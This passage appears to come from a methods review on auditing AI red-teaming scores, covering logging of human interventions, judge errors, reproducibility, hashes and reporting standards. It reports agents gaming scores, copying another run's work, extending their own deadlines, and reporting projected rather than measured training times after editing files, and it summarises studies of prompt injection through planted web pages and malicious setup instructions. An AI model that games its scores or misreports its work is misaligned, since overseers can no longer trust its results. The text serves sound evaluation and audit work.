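| Repairing the scorer | It has a bug | The team finds only the bugs that lower its score |

Interventions can also make a claim more modest. *MatHarness* (2026) describes an automated system for materials research that asks a person to sign off on the final claims. In its case study, an audit had already led to the withdrawal of one claim and the downgrading of others before that sign-off. The system keeps human decisions in the same record as the agent's, so readers can trace a conclusion back to both.

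### When the person has seen the scores

Suppose an attack runs one search on each of 50 goals, each search has a 30% chance of success, and 15 succeed. An operator watching the scores restarts 20 of the 35 failed searches because they look stuck. If the new searches have the same 30% chance, about six succeed, and the attack's success rate rises from 30% to about 42%. Even if the operator sincerely believes that those searches had hung, a report that leaves out the restarts misleads readers about how often one search per goal succeeds.

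Operators are much less likely to favour failing searches when choosing what to restart if they restart any search that has produced no output for ten minutes, without looking at its score. A written rule helps for the same reason if it leaves little to judgment, but a rule such as "restart if stuck" lets the operator decide which searches are stuck.

Seeing the scores can bias repairs, just as it can bias the removal of broken test items, because people look hardest for bugs when a result disappoints them. A log can't prevent this, but it can show readers which changes someone made after seeing the scores.

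### What an entry should contain

Suppose a team compares an attack with plain requests on 50 goals, with five responses per goal for each method. The attack scores lower than expected, and an operator finds a bug in the scorer. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:20, after both methods had generated all their responses |
| Person | Operator B |
| What they had seen | All attack scores (17 of 50 goals); no scores for plain requests |
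| Action | Changed the scorer to accept "Yes" as well as "yes"; re-scored every response from both methods; kept both versions of the scorer |
| Reason | The response for goal 8 looked like a success, but the scorer had ignored the judge's capitalised "Yes" |
| Affected records | All 500 verdicts re-scored; result changed for attack goals 8, 19 and 41 and plain-request goals 19 and 33 |
| Required by a written rule? | No; the plan doesn't cover scorer bugs |

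The repair is clearly right, but the entry shows that the operator found the bug while investigating a disappointing attack score. A reader might ask whether anyone looked equally hard for false successes. The team could address this by checking a random sample of the responses scored as successful attacks.

The person who makes a change should write the entry immediately, and software should record the time and file versions. The agent shouldn't be the only one keeping the log. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research runs by AI agents. In three, after the software had condensed the agent's conversation, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The researchers took all their times from the separate management records.

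### Correcting the attack and the baseline alike

In the example, the repair helps both methods, so a team that applied it only to the attack would exaggerate the attack's advantage:

| Scorer | Attack | Plain requests | Attack's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 4 goals |
| Repaired for the attack only | 20 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 7 goals |
| Repaired for both | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 5 goals |

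The same applies to labels that people correct by hand. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions to measure how often planted web pages led AI search agents to recommend an attacker's chosen product or service. In the baseline, which had no planted pages, the judge wrongly marked one answer about vitamin D as a success. After manual review corrected that label, the baseline had zero successes in 572 runs.

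The correction changes the baseline by less than 0.2 percentage points, and the researchers disclose it. But they describe no similar review of the attack results, where the judge counted 459 successes in 3,432 cases (13.4%). They checked the only success in the baseline, so an equivalent review would check all 459. At two minutes each, that would take about 15 hours, while a random sample of 100 would take under three and a half hours.

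If the judge mistook failed attacks for successes as rarely as it did baseline answers, about five of the 459 recorded successes would be wrong, and the success rate would fall to 13.2%. The true error rate could be higher because attack cases are harder to judge. The attackers' products were fictional, so a baseline answer would rarely mention one, but an agent that had read the planted pages might name the product to warn against it. The finding that many of the models are vulnerable would hold even if the judge had made a fair number of mistakes. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is more fragile because it rests on two successes in 264 cases.

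Chen and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, re-judge a sample of cases, and its verdicts all matched the first judge's. But the sample came only from GPT-5.4-mini's cases, so it provides almost no evidence about the 457 successes against the other models.

The researchers also reviewed all 264 files of the attack's planted text and made edits, such as removing hedges that weakened the attacker's claim. They softened two sources on ethical grounds, then ran a pilot to confirm that the new versions still worked. They describe the types of edit but withhold the file-by-file logs to avoid helping attackers. This precaution is reasonable, but they could publish how many files received each type of edit without revealing any of the text.

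### Saying exactly which labels changed

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, are more specific about where human judgment entered. They tested whether coding agents would install unsafe software packages when a project's setup instructions told them to. They ran eight of the attacks on nine combinations of model and harness, which gives 72 cells of ten runs each. A fixed rule scored each run, mainly from the record of what the agent had installed.

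All ten runs agreed in 56 cells. In the other 16, a language-model judge rechecked individual runs, and an author confirmed its labels. According to the appendix, the recheck never changed a cell's majority verdict. It could have affected at most 160 of the 720 runs, and readers can tell which cells contain them.

The paper does not report how many of those 160 labels changed, or in which direction. A cell counts as a detection if the agent caught the attack in at least six of ten runs, so a published score of 3 out of 10 could have been 1 or 5 before the second look without changing the majority verdict. The main text states that the judge never overrode the record of installed packages, but this does not show how many labels changed. A table of each cell's score before and after the second look would show how the scores changed.

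Reviewing only the cells with mixed results saves work but can miss an error that the rule produces every time. In one of the 56 unanimous cells, the unsafe package sometimes failed to install because the agent wrongly assumed the server was offline. The researchers correctly counted this as a failure to detect the attack, but a rule based only on whether the package was installed would have misclassified it. Reviewing a random sample of unanimous cells would help catch such errors.

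### Reporting results with and without the intervention

If people intervened only after the pipeline had generated its responses, the team can usually use the saved records to calculate the score with and without the intervention. It should publish both scores and say which it considers correct. It can also report how many labels would have to change to overturn the conclusion. In Bagmar and Saraf's main comparison, the same model caught an attack in 10 of 10 runs with one harness and 9 of 30 with another. At least 12 of the 21 misses would have to be labeling errors for the difference to lose statistical significance at the 5% level.

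Interventions during a search are harder to undo because they affect everything the search does afterwards. If someone rewrites the agent's instructions after round 40 of 60, the team can't tell from the logs what rounds 41 to 60 would have produced without the change. To find out, the team can save a copy of the search just before the change and let that copy continue untouched. Two searches can diverge by luck, so one such pair is weak evidence, and measuring the effect of human help takes several runs of each kind. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) compares seven levels of human involvement in an automated research system, from none to approval at every stage.

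An option that takes fewer resources is to report the best result from before the first intervention alongside the final result. The earlier result was produced with a smaller budget, so the difference between the two doesn't measure the effect of the intervention alone.

### What a claim of autonomy requires

The introduction to *Claudini* describes a loop that runs "absent any human in the loop". The methods section says that the cycle repeats autonomously but allows people to step in if the agent games the score or gets stuck. The paper discloses several interventions, though not in one place:

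- In the experiment on random strings of text, the researchers switched to a new target model whenever progress stalled, after experiments 19 and 63.
- When an agent running on GPT-5.5 found an unintended shortcut, they told it to stop using the shortcut and left that version out of the main comparison.
- When another GPT-5.5 agent began copying from a separate run on the same computers, they stopped it, rewound its conversation and let it continue from an earlier point.

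Each decision is defensible, and the paper rightly reports results with and without the shortcut. With it, GPT-5.5 had a loss of 0.04 on held-out strings (lower is better), ahead of every other agent. Without it, GPT-5.5's best version had a loss of 2.10, far behind the best versions from Claude Opus 4.6 (0.26) and Kimi K2.6 (0.24). The other two interventions are harder to assess. The paper doesn't define stalled progress, so the switches depended on someone's reading of the scores, and it doesn't report how much work the rewind discarded.

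The paper reports none of these interventions in the two runs behind its headline result, the attack on OpenAI's safety filter, but it doesn't state that there were none. In the first run, the agent gamed the score from about version 95 onwards. The method allows people to step in when this happens, but the paper doesn't say whether anyone did, or who decided when to stop the run.

The agent prompt, which the paper reprints from its code release, raises a similar question. It forbids methods from changing the length of the attack string, but the agent did this in that first run, so either the agent broke the rule or someone added it later. The prompt also tells the agent to log each new method and what to try next, but it has no field for human actions. With a dated log of interventions, readers could answer these questions.

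The evidence supports the narrower claim that agents designed and coded the new attack methods while people set up the task and sometimes steered or corrected the search. To claim more, a team should state which steps the agent carried out alone and how many interventions of each type occurred, even if there were none. It should also say whether the people involved had seen the scores and whether the team discarded any runs.

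*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* comes close to this standard. After the start message, the five runs received 19 further messages, all sent by a management agent with fixed wording: 12 to resume after a usage limit, two to resume after other stops and five to pass on a review. The logs contain no research advice, and the only human actions in the runs were setting an access key and opening the terminal.

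Labelling human interventions by type can hide how much they mattered. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every intervention and classes them all as strategic, because the agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. After progress levelled off, one intervention changed the brief to favour structural innovation over adjusting settings. The agent still did the work, but its later results don't show what it would have achieved under the original brief. In *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026), one of four listed interventions came after the agent's first attempt and sent it back to look for a more significant result. Publishing the list lets readers decide how autonomous the project was.

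### The cost of logging, and minor debugging

Logging takes little time if interventions are rare. The *Claudini* paper describes about five, counting each target switch separately. At five minutes per entry, logging them would take less than half an hour. A single GPT-5.5 run of 100 experiments takes about 32 hours at the reported pace. Early exploration involves many more changes, but the team needs full entries only for runs whose results it plans to publish.

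People need to write log entries only for changes that could affect what the pipeline generates, scores, excludes or reports. If they had to record every typing error and crashed script, nobody might read the log, and the extra work might discourage them from fixing things. Version-control software can automatically record file changes that don't need an entry, such as a new colour in a progress chart.

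Even small changes can have large effects, however. Chen and colleagues also tested three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. With OpenClaw's standard instructions, MiniMax-M2.7 searched the web in only 0.3% of cases. After the researchers added a clause telling the agent to search and made two other small changes, all three models searched in at least 99% of cases. An agent that doesn't search never sees the planted pages, so without the clause OpenClaw would have appeared to protect MiniMax-M2.7 almost completely. With the changes, the attack succeeded in 13.6% of cases. The researchers list all three changes and the reason for each, so readers know that the 13.6% applies to a modified version of OpenClaw.

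## Recomputing and auditing a reported score

An outsider who doubts a published success rate can recalculate it from the stored verdicts, rejudge the stored responses, or rerun the whole pipeline.

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate from stored verdicts | Attempt log, scoring code, plan | Dropped goals, wrong averages, departures from the plan | Wrong verdicts |
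| Judge the stored responses again | Full responses, success definition, judge prompt and version | The judge's mistakes, the effect of a different cutoff | Whether a new run would produce similar responses |
| Rerun the pipeline | All of the above, plus the attack code, the settings and the same target | A lucky result, undocumented steps | Why the new number differs, unless the old records survive |

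*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On a task about the root causes of security flaws, the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 100% under the benchmark's own rules, which leave unreadable answers out of the denominator. Only two of its 1,000 answers were readable, and both were correct. Counting all 1,000 answers gives 0.2%, which anyone with the stored verdicts could have calculated. But 0.2% is a poor estimate of the model's ability, because the other 998 answers were never properly scored. When the researchers reran the task with standardised prompts, settings and scoring, Gemma 4 scored 70.9%.

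Rescoring the same responses can change a score just as much. On another benchmark, a cybersecurity model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when each response had to match the correct answer exactly, and 80.0% when the same responses only had to begin with the correct answer.

Saved responses can explain a strange score when verdicts alone cannot. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a benchmark that limited answers to five tokens. The hosting service required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed, and the scoring script accidentally matched a few letters in the error messages. Anyone who read the responses would have seen the problem, but correcting the score required a new run. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

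### Why a rerun is often impossible

Many published studies can't be rerun, even with the right model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 conference papers on language models in software engineering. Eighteen used OpenAI models and appeared to supply complete code and data. Only five of those were complete enough to run, and the team couldn't fully reproduce the results of any of them, although two seemed partly reproducible. Written documentation can also fall short. Berriche and colleagues tracked nine pipeline settings for each of their eight benchmarks and found that documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings.

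Providers can withdraw hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, and better documentation can't solve that problem. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 uses of specific models in biomedical papers. In 42% of cases, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after its retirement. The count relies on abstracts and covers only the 50 most-used models, and journals in other fields may publish faster. But auditors usually come to a paper later than its first readers, so the share of results they can't rerun could well be higher.

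Providers sometimes retire the evaluated models within weeks. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently language models identify the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar finished the main measurements on 11 June 2026, and by 17 August the provider had retired ten of the fifteen models named in the study.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so parts of the analysis could still be checked. In one check of prompts measured more than once, models returned the same structure every time in 35 of 127 cases (28%) under one rule for merging the repeats, but in only 26 (20%) under an equally defensible rule that had been applied without being recorded.

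However, saved outputs can't help when a call returned nothing. An earlier version of the study called DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models inaccessible, a claim the paper now withdraws. Sarkar now suspects that a 60-second timeout in the study's own software caused the failures, but nobody can test this because the original models are no longer available.

A model that is still available may have changed while keeping the same name. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that results varied over time by 9% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5, and it recommends reporting exact version strings and dates. If a hosted model scores 60% on a rerun where the paper reported 70%, the cause could be an error in the paper, a change to the model or randomness. A team can reduce this ambiguity by recording which version each name pointed to, as *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*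 (2026) does. That study also saves every model call, so readers can regenerate its numbers offline without paying for new calls.

Models with downloadable weights avoid most of these problems, since anyone can keep a copy. For a study of a commercial model, the saved responses may be the only evidence that lasts, and the team should treat them as its main result.

### What to put in the package

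A release that supports recalculation and rejudging should contain:

- the attempt log, including failed calls, human interventions and every judge's raw scores
- the full responses, or a controlled way to see them
- the scoring code, in the version that produced the published number
- the judge's prompt, exact version and settings
- the frozen plan, with its date and any departures from it
- a hash of each file
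- pilots and other excluded runs, with the reason for each exclusion

The package should include pilot runs because a team can relabel a disappointing run as a pilot after seeing the result. If the package contains the excluded runs and their dates, a reader can compare them with the plan.

A single missing item can prevent readers from recomputing a score, even when other materials are available. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) releases its analysis scripts, judge prompt and summary tables, but not the raw responses or the score for each sample. Readers can therefore inspect the method but have no data to apply it to, and the paper states that the release does not permit independent recomputation.

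*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) describes a much fuller package. The study tests what an AI agent does when an action, such as sending an invoice, times out and the agent can't tell whether it worked. In some tests, the error message contains a malicious instruction to do something else, such as use a different address. The package includes the plans, the raw conversations, the actions the agent proposed, a ledger of the actions that took effect in the simulated system, and hashes of outside source files the study examined. It records excluded pilots, connection tests and failed calls separately from the 5,760 episodes it counts. An outsider can repeat the analysis offline without an account at any AI company.

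The ledgers had already exposed a scoring error that could not have been found from the agent's final answer alone. In 12 records inherited from an earlier pilot, a scorer that checked only whether the requested invoice existed gave the agent 10 successes. In two of these, the client's invoice had gone out before the timeout, and the agent then sent another one to an unauthorised address. Scoring the full ledger reduces the count to 8 successes out of 12.

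The package also has limits, which the paper states. OpenAI's service doesn't supply a fingerprint of the model's weights, so a later researcher can't prove that a rerun uses the same model. Retinraj froze the plan for the second collection before making its model calls but after seeing the original results, and therefore labels the comparisons from that collection exploratory. The package had no stable public address when the paper appeared, so its value to outsiders depends on whether it gets one.

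Happe and Cito (2026) wrote a separate replication report for *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, their study of AI agents that try to break into a simulated company network. They supply the attack software, a timestamped log of every run and the scripts that produced the paper's overview tables and graphs. Recalculating the tables and graphs takes little more than opening a container, which needs no network connection. A full rerun requires five virtual Windows machines, at least 48 gigabytes of memory and two to three hours for installation. The attacks damage the simulated network, so it should be rebuilt after each run. The researchers had to remove one Microsoft program from the setup because it had already become unavailable.

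Readers can even use the logs to check the report itself. One model appears as "o1-preview-2024-12-17" in the text but as "o1-2024-12-17" in the logs. A reader who had only the text might look for a model that doesn't exist. Wolfrath and colleagues list o1's retirement date as 23 October 2026. After that, even someone with the test network couldn't repeat that part of the study.

Scripts can't regenerate everything in the original paper, though, because professional penetration testers judged which attacks had worked or nearly worked. Checking those verdicts takes another expert. The report also recommends downloading the latest version of the software, which includes improved analysis scripts added after the experiments. An auditor should start with the archived version, because a difference in the results could otherwise come from the newer scripts.

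### What a hash proves

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single verdict in a log produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If a team publishes the hash of its log on 3 March and releases the log in June, a matching hash shows that the log hasn't changed since 3 March. The date must come from a source the team can't alter, such as a public registry, because otherwise the team could change the log, calculate the hash in June and backdate it.

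A matching hash doesn't show that the record is true. In *ReproBridge* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce results from machine-learning papers, and auditors checked whether results with the right numbers had been obtained properly. In one case, the reports gave projected training times instead of measured ones, listing 206 seconds instead of 32.5, and files were edited after the program had finished. A hash calculated after the edit would match the edited file. If software outside the agent's control had hashed the files as soon as the program stopped, the edited versions would not have matched. This check still wouldn't catch a false number that the program itself wrote.

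Auditors also make mistakes. Two automated auditors in that study examined the same 961 matching results from Claude Opus 5, and one rejected 43 while the other rejected none.

A hash also doesn't show that the record is complete. A team could run its pipeline five times, hash all five logs and release only the best one. *Beyond F1* (2026), a comparison of security scanners for AI models, addresses part of this problem by listing every combination of scanner and file that should appear. Its 510 records contain no duplicates and no gaps. An attack team can do the same with a numbered list of planned goals and attempts, but the list won't reveal an entire extra run that the team never mentioned. To detect one, an auditor could compare the number of calls in the log with the provider's billing records, which the team doesn't write.

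### Harmful outputs

The most important responses in a red-teaming audit are often ones the team shouldn't publish. Nguyen and colleagues say that a release should preserve what auditors need while handling sensitive outputs appropriately. This guidance doesn't settle how to handle those outputs, and every option makes the result somewhat harder to check.

| What the team releases | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
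|---|---|---|
| Verdicts under goal numbers, without text | Totals, averages, dropped goals | Every verdict |
| Redacted responses | Obvious errors, such as a refusal counted as a success | Whether the removed part was usable |
| Full text, for approved researchers | All the verdicts, if they are approved | That the team doesn't exclude its critics |
| Full text, for one outside auditor | The auditor's published findings | The auditor's skill and independence |

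Evaluators can publish the verdict on each question while withholding the text. Berriche and colleagues publish their aggregate scores in a shared format but leave out question-level content for ethical reasons. A reader who had only an aggregate score, such as Gemma 4's 100%, couldn't discover that 998 answers were missing. A list of question numbers and verdicts would reveal this without disclosing anything dangerous.

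Redacted responses are suitable for finding gross errors but not for calculating a new success rate, because the most dangerous detail is often the one that made a response count as a success. If a team removes the quantities from a set of instructions, a second judge may reasonably call the rest a vague outline.

A team can often combine these options. It could publish the refusals and other harmless failures in full, after screening them for harmful answers that the judge missed, and restrict access to the rest. It should also publish hashes of the restricted files before the audit, so the auditor can confirm that they are the files the team originally scored. If a file is very short, someone could guess its contents and test the guess against the hash, so the team should add random text before hashing it.

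The outside auditor should choose which responses to read. If the team selects 50 of 2,000 responses, an auditor can agree with all 50 verdicts and still know little about the others. The auditor should publish the number of responses checked, the number of disagreements and who paid for the work. Restricted access has a similar weakness if the team can turn down applicants without giving a reason. Published access rules would make such refusals easier to notice.

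### Auditing a claim of 84%

Suppose a team reports that an automated attack succeeds on 84% of harmful requests. Its pipeline collected five responses per request and counted a request as a success if any of the five passed. The team gives its auditors the full package, with restricted access to the responses.

| Step | Result | Record that makes it possible | What would stay hidden without it |
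|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim | 42 of 50 (84%) | Published report | – |
| Restore ten goals that had no valid candidate | 42 of 60 (70%) | Goal list in the frozen plan; invalid candidates in the log | That the attack failed on ten more goals |
| Apply an independent final judge | 33 of 60 (55%) | All saved responses | How far the score depends on the judge that guided the search |
| Have people review the responses blind | 27 of 60 (45%) | Saved responses; written success definition | Mistakes that both judges make |
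| Remove successes that needed hand-edited candidates | 25 of 60 (42%) | Intervention log; link from each candidate to its parent | That a person helped to write the attack |
| Score plain requests the same way | 12 of 60 (20%) | Five saved responses to each unmodified request | How often the target helps without an attack |

Restoring the ten goals takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to read a response. The restored goals count as failures because the claim is about how often the attack works.

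The fall from 42 to 33 doesn't show which judge is right, so people have to compare the responses with the written definition. With five responses for each of the 50 attack goals and 60 plain requests, there are 550 to read, which takes about nine hours at a minute each. The auditors mix the two sets and hide the judges' verdicts so that reviewers can't simply agree with the judges.

Reading only the responses on the 33 goals that the final judge accepted would save time, but reviewers who do so can only remove false successes, not add missed ones, so their errors are likely to push the result downward. In this audit, the reviewers also read the responses on the 17 goals that the judge rejected and found no successes. If the judge had missed real successes on three of those goals, the correct count would have been 30 of 60 (50%), but reviewing only the accepted goals would still have given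 27.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of a defence for AI agents, reviewed equal numbers of attacks that its judges had marked as successes and as failures. Every error the reviewers found was a failed attack marked as a success. Reviewing only the marked successes would have missed little, but the researchers could learn this only by checking the marked failures too. They warn that finding no missed successes in a sample doesn't mean there are none in the full set.

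The two hand-edited successes are real failures of the target, and they should count if the claim is about what a person can do with this software. But the report claims that the attack is automated, so the auditors exclude them. The software might have succeeded on those two goals without help, so its unaided result could be from 25 to 27 of 60. For 25 successes, the 95% interval is about 30% to 54%, which excludes the original 84%.

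Plain requests need no generated candidate, so the baseline covers all 60 goals, including the ten that the attack never reached. The attack succeeded on 13 more goals than the baseline, a difference of about 22 percentage points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 38 points for that difference. The attack seems to work better than asking plainly five times, though its success rate is half what the report claimed.

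The auditors should be careful about stating how much each problem contributed, because that depends on the order of the corrections. Restoring the ten goals first lowers the rate by 14 points, from 84% to 70%. Restoring them after all the corrections to the successes would lower it by about 8 points, from 50% (25 of 50) to about 42% (25 of 60). The final rate is the same either way.

If the team hadn't saved responses to the plain requests, the auditors would have to collect them from the target. With an open-weight model, this would take an afternoon. If the target was a hosted model that the provider has since retired, the auditors could still correct the 84% to 42%, but they couldn't find out how much of the 42% came from the attack.

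## Published reporting standards and whether they work

The auditors of the 84% claim relied on records the team had chosen to keep. Published guidance now advises evaluators to keep many of the same records, but none of it was written for automated attack searches.

The main US document is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It still seems to be a draft, since the guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July cites the January version, and no final text appears to have followed by 24 November. On that day, NIST opened comments on a separate draft about how much AI helps people carry out tasks (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). CAISI, the NIST centre responsible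 for AI 800-2, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

The two documents agree on a good deal, but they aren't independent. The Network's guide says it builds on AI 800-2. It also follows a February list of consensus areas that came out of a meeting CAISI hosted. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the list reflects much of CAISI's own work.

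Both documents are voluntary, and both mainly cover measuring what models can do. The Network explicitly excludes red-team testing from its scope, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but it asks evaluators who jailbreak a model during a capability test to record the methods and their effects.

Everything in the table below is voluntary. "Not mentioned" in the NIST column means the item does not appear in NIST's announcement, Princeton's detailed comment on the draft, or the summary in Smith (2026), *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The draft itself may cover it.

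| Record | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Network guide | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | Partly advised: consider publishing results for each item | Absent, though it advises reporting uncertainty | Advised: Miller asks for the number of questions and a standard error |
| Invalid candidates | Not mentioned | Absent, apart from advice to sort failures by type | Partly advised: Nguyen and colleagues log failed calls; Yang and colleagues report invalid candidates |
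| Judge validation | Not mentioned | Advised: compare the judge with people on a representative sample | Advised: Nguyen and colleagues also label responses on which judges disagree |
| Budget | Advised: document settings, including trials per item | Advised: document trials, reasoning effort and how attempts are combined | Advised: He and colleagues plot success at every budget; Nguyen and colleagues match the baseline |
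| Human intervention | Not mentioned | Partly advised: record each change to the protocol, the reason and the effect | No shared rule, though some studies list every intervention |
| Cheating checks | Advised: safeguards against cheating, with particular care over internet access | Advised: isolate the test and scan transcripts | No shared rule, though some studies use isolated scorers or auditing agents |
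| Recomputation | Advised as an emerging practice: release transcripts | Partly advised: keep full logs, code version and settings | Advised: Nguyen and colleagues save every prompt, response and score |

The weakest rows are those for invalid candidates and human intervention. This makes sense for guidance about benchmarks, where the questions exist before the run. But in an attack search, these are two of the easiest places for a score to go wrong.

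The guide's advice on keeping logs is strong, but it doesn't include sharing them with anyone. The Network wants evaluators to keep the full record of the model's work and a separate record of the judge's, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. This would make it harder to pass off a bad final run as a pilot. But a team could follow this advice, drop the ten goals for which it had no valid candidate, and still publish 42 of 50, with the evidence of the omission only on its own computers.

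The guide's support for registering plans is similarly limited. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes it as approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before anyone starts work with the model. Although the guide's steps for running an evaluation include setting the objective in advance, they don't include registering a plan.

Following all this advice costs money, and the Network admits that it doesn't know which items a small evaluator should put first. The attempt log is a good candidate because software can write most of it automatically and nearly every later check depends on it.

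### Princeton's objection

Researchers from Princeton University told NIST that its draft pays too little attention to reliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with real faults such as timeouts, yet failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

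The draft treats the number of trials per item as a tradeoff between cost and certainty. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want the final version to say that a single run can't establish reliable capability.

That warning would be worth adding, but a universal rule of five runs is harder to justify. An evaluator with time for 250 runs could test 50 tasks five times each or 250 tasks once. Testing more tasks usually gives a better estimate of average performance, because repeating a task usually adds less information than trying a new one. But only repeated runs can show whether the agent keeps failing on the same tasks. It would make more sense to require them for claims about consistency than for every benchmark score. The researchers also call their findings preliminary, since they used only a few benchmarks.

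Their case for releasing transcripts is stronger. In a test of customer-service agents, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, which the accuracy scores would not have shown. Agents that can move money are a good example of why the researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a precondition for evaluating an agent's safety.

They also found that a faulty answer key can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. An agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When they kept only tasks they had verified, nearly every agent's predictability score improved.

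### What the EU asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a binding rule. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial testing.

According to the Network, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the result must be correct under the test conditions and be informative about real use, and others must be able to reproduce it. The code also requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more.

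Random samples are much better evidence than examples the developer picked, but five are far too few to check a success rate. If a judge got 10% of its verdicts wrong, a random sample of five responses would include none of the mistakes 59% of the time. The code also sets no common format for raw counts, invalid candidates or human interventions, so two developers could both comply and still submit results that the AI Office can't compare.

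### HarmBench: shared software instead of a rule

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues tried to solve the comparison problem with software. HarmBench supplied 510 harmful behaviours, a standard response length and a trained classifier to act as judge. In the original study, they used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Teams that ran HarmBench unchanged used the same setup without having to follow written instructions.

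HarmBench fixed some problems, including the effect of response length on success rates. But it didn't give every attack the same number of calls to the target, and He et al. later showed that this number can determine which attack looks stronger.

Using the same judge didn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier missed a much larger share of the successful attacks against Llama 3, which came out after HarmBench, than against Llama 2. So even if two papers used the same judge in the same way, their results could still show the wrong model as safer.

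Researchers were also free to ignore HarmBench. Many of the red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed didn't define harm. Some of those papers may predate HarmBench, so the review can't show how much HarmBench changed the field, but it does suggest that good shared software hadn't solved the problem of missing definitions by mid-2025.

### Do reporting rules change results?

No study appears to have tested whether reporting rules change the success rates that AI red teams publish. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have had public registries for much longer.

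*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all supported by the same US institute. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare their main outcome in advance, opened in 2000.

| Published | Trials | Significant benefit on the main outcome |
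|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have causes other than registration. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a shift from placebos to tougher comparisons, because the mix of comparisons hadn't changed, and industry sponsorship made no difference. But the registered trials were also the later trials, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000.

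The registry explanation is more convincing because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, which is close to the rate before 2000. Switching outcomes could therefore produce a gap of about this size, though this doesn't prove that earlier researchers did so.

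An attack team that picks its judge, cutoff or number of attempts after seeing the scores has the same freedom. Registration might therefore lower published attack success rates too, although nobody knows by how much.

Registering a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered or published plans and found 58 with discrepancies that called for a correction letter. On average, each trial reported about five extra outcomes without saying that they weren't in the plan. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The plans made it possible to find the discrepancies, but outsiders still had to check for them.

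Checklists have a weaker record. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) studied 1,689 manuscripts about animal research submitted to PLOS ONE. The journal requested a completed reporting checklist for a randomly chosen half. None of the 672 accepted manuscripts in either group complied fully with the guidelines. The checklist clearly improved one item, the description of how the animals were kept, where compliance was 74% with the checklist and 52% without it. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and the result suggests that requesting a checklist does very little to improve reporting.

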